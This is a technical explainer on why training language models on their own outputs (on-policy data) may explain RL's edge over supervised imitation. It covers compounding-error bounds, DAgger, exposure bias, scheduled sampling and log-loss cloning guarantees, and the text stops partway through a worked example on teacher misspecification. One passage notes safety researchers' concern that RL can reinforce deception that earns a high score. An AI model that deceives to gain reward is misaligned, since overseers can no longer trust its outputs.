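# On-policy and off-policy training data as an explanation of why imitation falls short

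## Who generates the training data and who grades it

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Developers then train it for particular work, such as answering questions or solving problems. This stage, called post-training, mainly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects good answers from people or a stronger model and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the highly graded answers more likely.

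RL often produces a more capable model than SFT. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used each method to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems. The resulting models scored about the same in mathematics. On twelve tests of reasoning outside mathematics, RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct answer per problem gave a lower score than RL.

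In RL, unlike in imitation, the model trains on answers it wrote itself and receives grades instead of a text to copy. One explanation is that imitation falls short of RL mainly because the model trains on answers it didn't write, and that the reward matters less than it seems to. Testing this explanation requires separating the effects of the two differences.

### One problem and one student

Suppose a small model, the student, gets the question "What is 4 + 3 × 5?" and writes "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35, so the answer is 35." The right answer is 19, because multiplication comes first.

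The student produces this line one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The student's *policy*, written π, is the rule that assigns those probabilities. The *state* is everything the policy conditions on at a step. For text, the state is the question plus the tokens written so far, and many papers call it the *prefix*. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that text is simpler in one way than most RL problems, because adding the chosen token to the prefix fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

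A complete output sampled from a policy is a *rollout*, or trajectory. Its length in tokens is the *horizon*, H: a couple of dozen here, and many thousands for a long mathematical solution. With x for the question and y for the answer, the probability of a rollout is the product of its steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

An early choice therefore changes every later state. After writing "4 + 3 = 7", the student has to continue from a prefix that a competent teacher would hardly ever write. A student trained only on the teacher's solutions has few if any examples of how to do that, so one mistake makes the next more likely. This is called *compounding error*.

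### Authorship and signal

The developer must decide who writes the outputs the student trains on. They could be a teacher's ("3 × 5 = 15, and 4 + 15 = 19") or the student's own flawed line. Data are *on-policy* if they are sampled from the current student and *off-policy* if they come from any other source, including a human, another model or an older version of the student. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank this distinction above differences in the training objective because it determines which states the student trains on and which of its failures are revealed.

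The developer must also decide what training signal to attach to the data. The simplest option is to have the model copy the given text, which means training raises the probability of every token in it. Training a model to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited is called *behavior cloning*, and SFT is behavior cloning for language models.

Another option is for a teacher model to score each token in the student's line by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point. In the example, the first equals sign gets a low score because the teacher would have continued with the multiplication. "7 × 5 = 35" is penalized only lightly, since it is correct given what precedes it. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows a real case in which a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The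 teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because by then that answer was entirely predictable.

The signal can also be a single score at the end. A program compares 35 with 19, finds that they differ, and gives the student's whole rollout a zero. A score from an automatic check like this is called a *verifiable reward*. A zero shows that the rollout failed but not where, however many tokens it contains.

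The common methods combine authorship and signal as follows.

| Method | Who writes the outputs | What signal is attached |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A human or another model | Copy this |
| Filtered sampling | The student | Copy this, for outputs that pass a check |
| Offline preference learning | The student before training, or another model | A verdict on which of two complete outputs is better |
| Outcome RL | The student, afresh during training | A score at the end |
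| On-policy distillation | The student, afresh during training | A score per token from a teacher |

Switching from SFT to outcome RL changes both who generates the training data and who grades it, so RL's better results alone are weak evidence about which change matters. The two can be varied separately. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduces a training method with an adjustable fraction of outputs that the student writes. At 0 the student trains on a fixed dataset, and at 1 it trains entirely on its own outputs. The teacher supplies the same kind of token-level signal at every setting.

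Filtered sampling resembles both imitation and RL. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that an RL algorithm that weights correct answers by 1 and wrong answers by 0 is equivalent to sampling from the model and running SFT on the correct answers. Most RL in current use also assigns negative weights, which SFT does not. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several rollouts for one question and compares each with the group average. Below-average rollouts get a negative weight, so training makes them less likely.

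*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies preference methods by whether they sample from the current model and by whether they lower the probability of bad outputs. Some methods do only one of these. An experiment that attributes RL's advantage over imitation to on-policy data therefore has to show that the advantage doesn't come from lowering the probability of bad outputs.

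### Offline is different from off-policy

*Offline* training uses a dataset fixed in advance, while *online* training gathers data or feedback as it runs. These terms describe when the data is collected, whereas on-policy and off-policy describe who generates it. For example, training is online but off-policy if the developer keeps asking a human expert for new solutions while it runs.

The opposite mixture, offline training on nearly on-policy data, is more common. A developer samples answers from the student before training, then trains it on that fixed set. At the first update the data are nearly on-policy, because the student has not changed since it wrote them. The student changes with each update, so by the end the answers come from an outdated version. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up of this kind, called Self-SFT, which keeps only the starting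 model's correct answers. This filter is one reason the data are not fully on-policy even at the start, since correct answers are a biased sample of what the student writes.

Offline preference learning can also begin with on-policy data. In the standard recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the starting model writes two answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers often prefer to reuse public comparisons of another model's answers, which makes the data off-policy from the first step. To reduce the mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers.

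Training can also fall anywhere between fully online and offline. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this range with one number, s, which is how many updates the student goes through before its latest weights are copied to the model that writes the answers. Fully online training has s = 1 and offline training has s = ∞, and they also tested values of 5, 10 and 100. Algorithms usually considered on-policy often make several updates from one batch of rollouts and correct for the small drift by reweighting. Song and Zheng (2026) observe in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that an old rollout remains stale even if a teacher grades it again, because its prefixes still come from an older version of the student.

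### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the literature states the contrast between imitation and RL in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions. Write q for the teacher's policy and π for the student's. The two directions are

forward KL: KL(q ‖ π) = Σ_y q(y | x) log [ q(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ q) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

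Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs and is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher would write. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs and is large when the student writes things the teacher would not. Both are zero when the policies agree.

If the student can represent the expert's policy exactly, the expert is *realizable*, and forward and reverse KL lead to the same ideal. Otherwise the setting is *misspecified* and the student has to compromise. Suppose the teacher opens its solution with "3 × 5" in 49.5% of cases, with "5 × 3" in 49.5%, and with the mistaken "4 + 3 =" in 1%. Student A gives each opening a third of its probability. Student B gives 98% to "3 × 5" and 1% to each of the others. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.36 for A and 1.59 for B, so A is the better match by that measure even though it makes the mistake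 a third of the time. The reverse KL is 0.91 for A and 0.63 for B, so B is the better match even though it rarely uses "5 × 3", which is also correct. This is why forward KL is commonly called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

The loss in SFT equals the forward KL plus a constant that the student cannot change. For RL the derivation takes one more step. Developers commonly maximize the expected reward r minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting policy π₀. The best policy for that goal is π₀ reweighted by reward:

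π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. As Chen and colleagues set out, the RL objective then equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, so maximizing it minimizes a reverse KL.

On-policy data and reverse KL are separate choices, although they go together for whole outputs, where reverse KL is an average over the student's outputs and so calls for samples from the student. For single tokens, a developer can compute the mismatch over the next token in either direction, whoever wrote the prefix. For example, the basic on-policy loss of Agarwal and colleagues applies forward KL at prefixes that the student wrote.

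On-policy data are also limited by their *coverage*, which is how much probability the data source gives to the outputs a good policy would produce. If the student never begins with the multiplication, its own samples will not contain the correct method, and a grader can only choose among wrong solutions. A teacher's solutions supply the missing method immediately.

### The claim under test

The strong form of the claim is that the source of the data explains the whole gap between imitation and RL. If so, training the student to imitate outputs it wrote itself should close the gap, and changing the training signal while keeping the same source should make little difference. Work on shortening a model's reasoning supports something close to this. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares SFT on continually resampled outputs with an off-policy variant that trains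 on a fixed dataset. The model trained on resampled outputs quickly learned to reason more briefly and kept its accuracy, while the off-policy variant shortened its answers only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy. The paper identifies on-policy data as the primary driver, ahead of elaborate objectives or reward design. However, the task is narrow, since the model already has the ability and only needs to use fewer words.

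The weak form of the claim is that the data source explains much of the gap. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) calls on-policy data "a critical factor" in how well fine-tuned models generalize. Other causes may also contribute, such as training that makes bad outputs less likely, the detail in the training signal and the amount of data. The amount differed in the comparison by Hou and colleagues, where RL trained on eight rollouts per problem and SFT on one. When they enlarged the SFT dataset to about 138,000 examples to match RL's total, SFT did about as well as RL on general reasoning, although its data were still fixed in advance.

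"Gap" also needs a fixed meaning, since it can refer to skill on the trained task, performance on unfamiliar tasks, or how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran some of the cleanest experiments on data source, and they mainly measured forgetting. The strong form could hold for forgetting but fail for the other two.

The answer matters to developers who would rather imitate than optimize a reward. Some safety researchers worry that RL reinforces whatever earns a high score, including deception, and Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* questions whether imitation is that safe, arguing that a model good enough to copy human decisions would probably acquire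 its own planning process. If the strong form holds, a developer who favors imitation could close the capability gap by changing who generates the data. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) is an attempt in that direction that keeps the SFT loss unchanged and uses sampling to make off-policy data more on-policy. The developer would still need to choose a method carefully, because filtered sampling reintroduces a reward through the check that selects the outputs, and on-policy distillation needs a teacher that can judge the student's own prefixes.

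## How small errors compound when a model learns only from expert data

The worry that a student will fail in states its teacher never visited predates large language models and comes from research on robots and video games. In that research, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy's losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Supervised learning normally assumes that training examples and the examples a model meets in use come from the same source. A policy violates this assumption because its own actions determine which states it meets next.

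### The quadratic bound

A task has H steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. A student that clones this expert picks a different action with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound limits how much more loss the student incurs than the expert once the student acts alone.

Until its first mistake, the student does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the student's error rate on the expert's states at that step. From then on the student may be somewhere its training never covered, and nothing guarantees that it will act sensibly. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at the mistaken step and at every later one, which makes H − t + 1 in all. Summing over the possible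 times of the first mistake gives

extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σ_t ε_t = H × Hε = εH²

The error rates ε_t add up to Hε because ε is their average. The bound has a second factor of H because each mistake can spoil up to H steps.

Suppose that ε is 0.001 at every step, that the expert pays nothing, and that the student pays 1 at every step from its first mistake onward. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected cost in this case as

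Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

If the student instead recovers within one step, each mistake costs 1 and the expected total is only Hε.

| Steps (H) | Expected cost, no recovery | Expected cost, recovery within one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 1,136 | 2 |

Doubling the rollout length H from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the total error if the model can't recover from mistakes, but only doubles it if the model can. The quadratic growth fades once H passes 1/ε, here 1,000 steps, because most rollouts have gone wrong by then and the total error of a rollout can't exceed H.

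For 100 steps the bound is 10, about twice the cost in the table, because it also covers students whose mistakes come early. For example, a student that errs only at the first step, with probability 0.1, still has an average error rate of 0.001. It loses all 100 steps a tenth of the time, so its expected cost is exactly 10.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the student's states

More demonstrations lower ε, but they still show only the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing states by letting the student act. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

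1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation. The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, at a rate that shrinks each round, because early policies make mistakes that lead to states better policies will never reach. DAgger is still imitation and uses no reward. The student's actions determine which states are visited, and the expert supplies the action to copy in each one.

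Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A human supplied the correct steering for each image. With plain cloning, more demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and taught the student little about getting back from the edge. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labeled images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert labeled those positions and later policies learned to get free. In both games, cloning stopped improving as the dataset grew, while DAgger kept improving with the same amount of data, so cloning was limited by which states its data covered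 rather than by the number of examples.

Each new policy may reach new states, so it is not obvious that this procedure should settle down. The proof relies on a property called *no regret*. Over many rounds, the average error of the policies, each measured on the states collected in its own round, approaches the error of the best single policy on all the states together. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so at least one has an error nearly that low in the states it reaches by itself. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to H. The proof also assumes that the loss function has a single well-defined minimum (strong convexity), which is not true for large neural networks.

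### Recoverability

A low error rate in the student's own states limits the damage only if mistakes are repairable. The *recoverability coefficient*, μ, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected remaining cost of taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy, π*. Then μ is the smallest number for which

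Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ≤ μ

holds for every action in every state the student reaches.

The bound for DAgger follows from comparing two rollouts. In one, the student acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. In the other, the student acts for only t − 1 steps before the expert takes over. They differ only in who chooses the action at step t. The student chooses differently from the expert with probability ε_t, now measured in the student's own states, and each such choice adds at most μ. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end, one step at a time, turns the expert's rollout into the student's, so the total is

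extra cost ≤ Σ_t μ ε_t = μHε

With ε at 0.001 and μ at 1, this gives the 0.1 and 0.2 in the table. If the expert needs up to five steps to repair a mistake, the bounds are 0.5 and 1. If no repair is possible, μ can be as large as H, and the bound is again εH².

The two bounds use different error rates, however. A student that must also act correctly in states the expert rarely visits may have a larger ε than a clone tested only on the expert's states, particularly if the student is too simple to represent the expert's policy everywhere.

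A cloned policy may also fail to recover from mistakes that the expert could recover from. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three small tasks in which one state has a loss of 0 and all others have a loss of 1. Even when the expert could return to the zero-loss state in one step, cloning can lose on the order of εH² because the demonstrations never show the return. When the return takes k steps, DAgger's loss is on the order of kHε. When there is no way back, every method can lose on the order of εH².

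Rajaraman and colleagues proved a more general version of the negative result. The standard example of quadratic loss assumes an error rate instead of deriving it from the amount of data, and cloning from a single demonstration would have made no errors in that example. They therefore constructed harder tasks and showed that any learner with N demonstrations in a task with |S| states can lose on the order of |S|H²/N. Letting the learner act for N episodes and query the expert during them doesn't improve this rate, which plain cloning already achieves when the expert is deterministic. In a state it never reached in training, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads, and in these tasks it can't recover from a wrong guess. DAgger therefore gains nothing over cloning in the worst case. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a DAgger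 variant in which the expert labels whole trajectories needs no more data than cloning, even without recoverability.

The racing game was a favorable test because it put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. In many real tasks, mistakes are harder to recover from. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that μ is small only if no single poor action does much harm, a condition that often fails in risk-sensitive settings. Their method has the expert take control whenever the student's intended action looks too harmful, so the student is less likely to reach an unrecoverable state. They also note that human experts in DAgger must say what they would do without being in control, so they get no feedback from their own actions and their labels are likely to get worse.

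### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Researchers on text generation call this problem *exposure bias*. The model trains on prefixes that a person or teacher wrote, which is called *teacher forcing*, but in use it continues from its own tokens.

Errors can compound even in pure sequence prediction. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor errs with probability ε when it sees the correct previous output. If ε is 0.001, the expected number of mistakes over 100 steps is 0.1 when the predictor always sees correct previous outputs, but about 4.7 when it has to rely on its own. The effect was much smaller in a handwriting test that Ross and colleagues ran. A program that read words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue, got 83.6% of letters right after training with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. One wrong guess did little harm to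 the next because the image of each letter still carried most of the information.

The harm a bad token does in a longer text depends on whether the student can correct it and how the text is graded. A student that has written "4 + 3 = 7" can still add that the multiplication should come first, and a grader who checks only the final answer will not penalize the detour. If the format leaves no room for a correction, the same mistake is permanent. Grading only the final answer also caps the penalty for a whole rollout at 1. Even if every mistake made the final answer wrong, a per-token error rate ε of 0.001 would ruin 9.5% of 100-token rollouts and 18% of 200-token rollouts, which is roughly linear growth. Later theory shows that cloning with the log loss used in SFT can, under some conditions, avoid dependence on the horizon.

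*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues at Google, 2015) was an early attempt to reduce exposure bias. At each step of a sequence during training, the model predicted the next token after either the reference token or one it had generated itself, chosen at random. The probability of using the reference token was high at the start, when the model's own output was close to random, and gradually decreased.

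On image captioning, inserting some of the model's own words during training raised CIDEr, a score of overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1, and the method helped win a captioning competition in 2015. Two control experiments make this result harder to interpret. Inserting random words instead raised CIDEr to 90.9, so on this measure more than half of the gain came from practice with noisy prefixes of any kind. On BLEU-4, another overlap score, random words gave less than a quarter of the gain. Training on the model's own words from beginning to end lowered CIDEr to 49.7.

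Scheduled sampling differs from DAgger in how it chooses the label. The target remains the next token of the original reference even when the prefix has changed, as the pseudocode in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) shows. Suppose the reference solution is "3 × 5 = 15, and 4 + 15 = 19", and the model's sample replaces the opening "3" with "4". Training still pushes the model toward "× 5 = 15", which produces the false equation "4 × 5 = 15". An expert who saw the new prefix would continue differently. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports a similar objection by Huszár, who argued in 2015 that the strategy is inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not lead the model to the true distribution. Because the labels were wrong for the changed prefixes, the poor result of scheduled sampling at full strength is weak evidence against on-policy data.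 A true DAgger for text needs an expert to respond to every prefix the student writes, which is a lot of work for people but easy for a teacher model, as in on-policy distillation.

### Do language models really drift?

Early measurements of exposure bias disagreed, and they used models far smaller than current ones. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if a model's own prefixes harm its writing, human prefixes should improve it. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and compared its continuations of the two kinds of prefix. Human prefixes improved the scores by only about 1%, and the advantage did not grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored the quality of continuations of 60-token prefixes at 3.61 after human text and 3.59 after the model's own.

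He and colleagues also damaged prefixes deliberately. Shuffling the words lowered one quality score by about 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it counteracts the accumulation of errors. A small μ would look like this if the student, and not just an expert, could repair the damage. However, their main test measures whether a continuation resembles ordinary text, not whether it follows correctly from the prefix. They acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix entirely would pass. A fluent continuation of a wrong calculation can also count as a recovery.

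In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion using a measure from imitation learning. Classically, a cloned policy's total error ranges from Hε if errors do not accumulate to H²ε in the worst case. They applied this range to text generation, where H is the length in tokens and ε is the average mismatch per token, measured as a forward KL. They had the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens, and used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert. The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically with length.

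The effect is smaller than this growth suggests. When the model always chose its most likely token, total error was 61% above the level expected without accumulation. Ordinary sampling reduced the excess to 39%, and sampling with extra randomness reduced it to 25%. The worst-case bound would allow errors hundreds of times above that level at such lengths. The excess also depended heavily on how tokens were picked, even though the model stayed the same. Always choosing the most likely token produced loops, such as a repeated sentence about a broken blockade, and randomness helped the model avoid them. Arora and colleagues also showed that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts human text, barely reflects the problem. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with error per token on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token that accumulated during generation.

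The two results are compatible if a small model keeps writing plausible Wikipedia prose while drifting away from what an expert would have written. We can't infer much from either about reasoning, where one wrong step can make a fluent continuation worthless.

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on solutions from a much larger teacher, then compared the student's next-token predictions after its own prefixes with its predictions after the teacher's prefixes. The divergence generally increased as the reasoning got longer, which they interpret as accumulating error. It could also reflect harmless differences, since two correct solutions that take different routes have different next tokens. The teacher's own predictions also diverged more and more between the two kinds of prefix. The measurement is good evidence that the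 student's states move away from the training data, but not that the student makes more mistakes there.

A more direct measure compares the student with the teacher at the same prefix. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) define exposure bias as the student's mismatch with the teacher on student-written prefixes minus its mismatch on teacher-written ones. They also estimate how much harm one token can do by forcing that token at one prefix, letting the teacher choose all the others, and measuring how much the student's mismatch rises. This resembles μ, but it gives a value for each token instead of one worst case for the whole task. They call a point a bridge if the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and a garden if many tokens will do, such as "great" or "excellent".

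This distinction led them to reduce exposure bias by improving the training signal on the teacher's text, without student-written data. Training on the teacher's full range of next-token probabilities suits gardens but leaves some probability on dangerous tokens at bridges. Training on the one token the teacher actually wrote concentrates probability where precision matters. They combined the two signals to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on text from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student matched the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes than it did when trained on full probabilities alone, but its exposure bias fell by more than enough to compensate, and its benchmark scores rose. Across their main set of seven teacher–student pairs, methods built on this combination also beat the on-policy distillation methods they tested, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

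## When a fixed set of demonstrations is enough

The quadratic bound limits the damage that a given error rate per step can do, but it does not give the number of demonstrations the student needs to perform nearly as well as the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answered that question for the log loss used in SFT. For each of the expert's tokens, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave it. They proved that the number of demonstrations need not grow with H if the student can represent the expert's policy and the total reward stays within a fixed range. They also proved that online methods such as DAgger cannot improve on cloning with the log loss in the worst case.

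### Counting bad answers instead of bad tokens

If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the classical bound is RHε. When every step carries its own reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound is H²ε. When a program checks only the final answer, R is 1 and the bound drops to Hε, because a rollout can lose at most 1 in total reward however early it goes wrong.

Removing the other factor requires measuring error over whole rollouts. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of mismatch between two distributions P and Q:

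D²(P, Q) = Σ_y (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they have no outputs in common. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the argument has four steps:

1. SFT adds up the log loss over all the tokens of a demonstration. The sum is minus the log probability of the whole demonstration, so SFT selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely. Suppose the student chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. A standard result in statistics then says that after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the student's rollouts and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The length of the rollouts does not appear.
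2. Let ρ be the probability that the student and the expert choose differently at least once during a rollout. A rollout without a disagreement earns the same reward as the expert's, and a rollout with one loses at most R. The extra cost is therefore at most Rρ.
3. The value of ρ is the same whether the student or the expert is acting, because both are in the same state until they first disagree. The classical argument pays a factor of H to get from the expert's states to the student's, and this argument pays nothing.
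4. The expert never produces a rollout that contains a disagreement, so all the probability that the student gives to such rollouts counts as mismatch. This makes ρ at most 4D².

Putting the steps together gives

extra cost ≤ Rρ ≤ 4R D² ≤ 8R log(|Π|/δ) / n

Suppose Π contains a million policies, δ is 0.05 and a program checks only the final answer. With 10,000 demonstrations, the student's accuracy is at most about 1.3 percentage points below the expert's, whether the answers are 200 or 20,000 tokens long. For this to hold, the error rate per token has to be about a hundred times lower in the longer answers. This is possible because n counts complete demonstrations, so the total number of tokens the student learns from still grows with H.

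The guarantees compare as follows, leaving out constants and writing L for log |Π|.

| Method | One reward per answer (R = 1) | A reward at every step (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, classical analysis | HL/n | H²L/n |
| DAgger | μHL/n | μHL/n |
| Cloning with log loss | L/n | HL/n |

L must not grow with H. It stays fixed if the student applies the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If the student instead learns a separate rule for each step, L grows in proportion to H and the quadratic dependence on H returns. The result is consistent with the lower bound of order |S|H²/N that Rajaraman and colleagues proved, because the policies in their tasks have a separate table of actions for every step. Online data can help such students, because the guarantee for a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R with the recoverability coefficient μ, which may be much smaller.

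Foster and colleagues constructed a task for students that share parameters across steps, with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. When each step carries a reward, every method, online or offline, loses at least on the order of H/n on this task. Mistakes in the task are easy to repair (μ = 1), so recoverability alone does not give online methods an advantage.

### What the guarantee leaves open

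A worst-case result doesn't rule out online data helping in particular tasks, and Foster and colleagues constructed some where it does. In one two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the second is a simple correction. Cloning has to learn the pattern, so it needs more demonstrations as the pattern gets more complex. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction, which takes a handful of episodes. In another task, one state reveals which policy the expert is following, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately explores finds this state quickly, whereas cloning and DAgger both miss it. Neither advantage depends on the length of the task, and Foster and colleagues describe the examples as somewhat contrived.

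The four-step argument also assumes a deterministic expert, but a teacher model normally samples its tokens. When the expert samples its actions, the guarantee weakens to order R√(L/n), so halving the error bound takes four times as many demonstrations. With one reward per answer, H still does not appear in the bound. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², but the matching lower bound also applies to online methods.

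Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game Beamrider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps and rewards scaled to keep R fixed. The loss relative to the expert barely changed with the horizon on the walking task and shrank slightly on Beamrider. But in their one text-like task, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the loss grew with sequence length when the number of demonstrations was held fixed. They attribute this to an increase in L, because longer sequences need a more complex policy. The size of the expert network's weights did increase with length, which supports this explanation, but it is only a rough proxy for complexity. Long reasoning problems may resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, because problems with longer solutions are often harder.

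### A student that cannot copy its teacher

Developers often train a small student on the outputs of a much larger teacher, which the student probably cannot represent exactly. The student's error can then grow with the horizon H again. If even the best available student disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, more demonstrations cannot remove that error. Foster and colleagues note that the resulting shortfall in reward can be of order RHε for cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions. They recover a bound without H for the log loss, but only by assuming that some available student is close to the expert over complete rollouts, which is a much stronger requirement.

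Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that misspecification causes problems even when errors cannot compound. They treat a complete response as a single action, so the horizon H is 1.

Suppose a teacher answers arithmetic questions instantly 99% of the time and writes out the steps 1% of the time. The student is too small to answer instantly, so for each question it can write one of two worked solutions, only one of which is correct. The teacher and the best possible student would both get every question right, but 99 of every 100 demonstrations contain no information about which worked solution the student should choose.

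The coverage coefficient measures this problem. With π* for the best policy the student can represent and q for the teacher's policy, it is the largest value of

C = π*(y | x) / q(y | x)

over all questions and responses. In the example C is 1/0.01, or 100. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any offline learner with N demonstrations there is a problem of this kind on which it loses at least on the order of

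min{1, C log |Π| / N}

so the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to C. If the student can represent an optimal teacher exactly, C is 1 and the difficulty vanishes.

An online student can generate one of its two worked solutions and query the teacher's probability for it. The teacher gives 1% to the correct solution and zero to the other, so one query per question is enough to identify the correct one. However, the online and offline students differ in their training signal as well as in who writes the texts. The offline student sees only texts sampled from the teacher, while the online student also gets the teacher's probability for a text of its own.

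The online guarantee does not depend on fresh data either. The algorithm in the proof samples all its responses from the model before training begins, and the teacher scores them. The guarantee then depends on how much probability the starting model gives to good answers, and this coverage is likely to be better than that of an unfamiliar teacher. Training is therefore offline, and the data are on-policy only at the start. The proof requires responses from a model that resembles the student, even if the student has since changed.

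### When a teacher's score leads to a good student

The teacher's probabilities are useful only if they favor correct answers among those the student can write. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for a response, such as its log probability, into three parts:

score(x, y) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

The first term is the reward r multiplied by a number α, which sets how strongly the score depends on r. The term h contains everything else the teacher prefers, such as brevity. The term b depends only on the question, so it cannot affect which response scores higher.

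Suppose training brings the student's average score within ε of the best that any available student can reach. The student may still earn a low reward if it makes up the difference through h. The *misspecification–reward alignment condition* limits this. It requires that no student with such a high score gains more than δ from h relative to a good reference student π*. Subtracting one student's average score from the other's then gives

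V(π*) − V(π) ≤ (ε + δ) / α

where V is the expected reward. The condition holds if the teacher's other preferences are weak compared with α. It also holds if the student cannot act on them. For example, a teacher may prefer concise solutions when every accurate student of a given size needs long ones.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with responses that are points in a plane. A response earns a reward of 1 if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The teacher's responses scatter around the point (−2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The two types of student have the same scatter but can place their centers only on certain lines:

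- A student whose horizontal coordinate must be 0 gets closest to the teacher at (0, 2). Its expected reward is 0.977, the same as the teacher's.
- A student whose two coordinates must be equal gets closest at (0, 0). Its expected reward is only 0.5, although it could have earned 0.977 at (2, 2).

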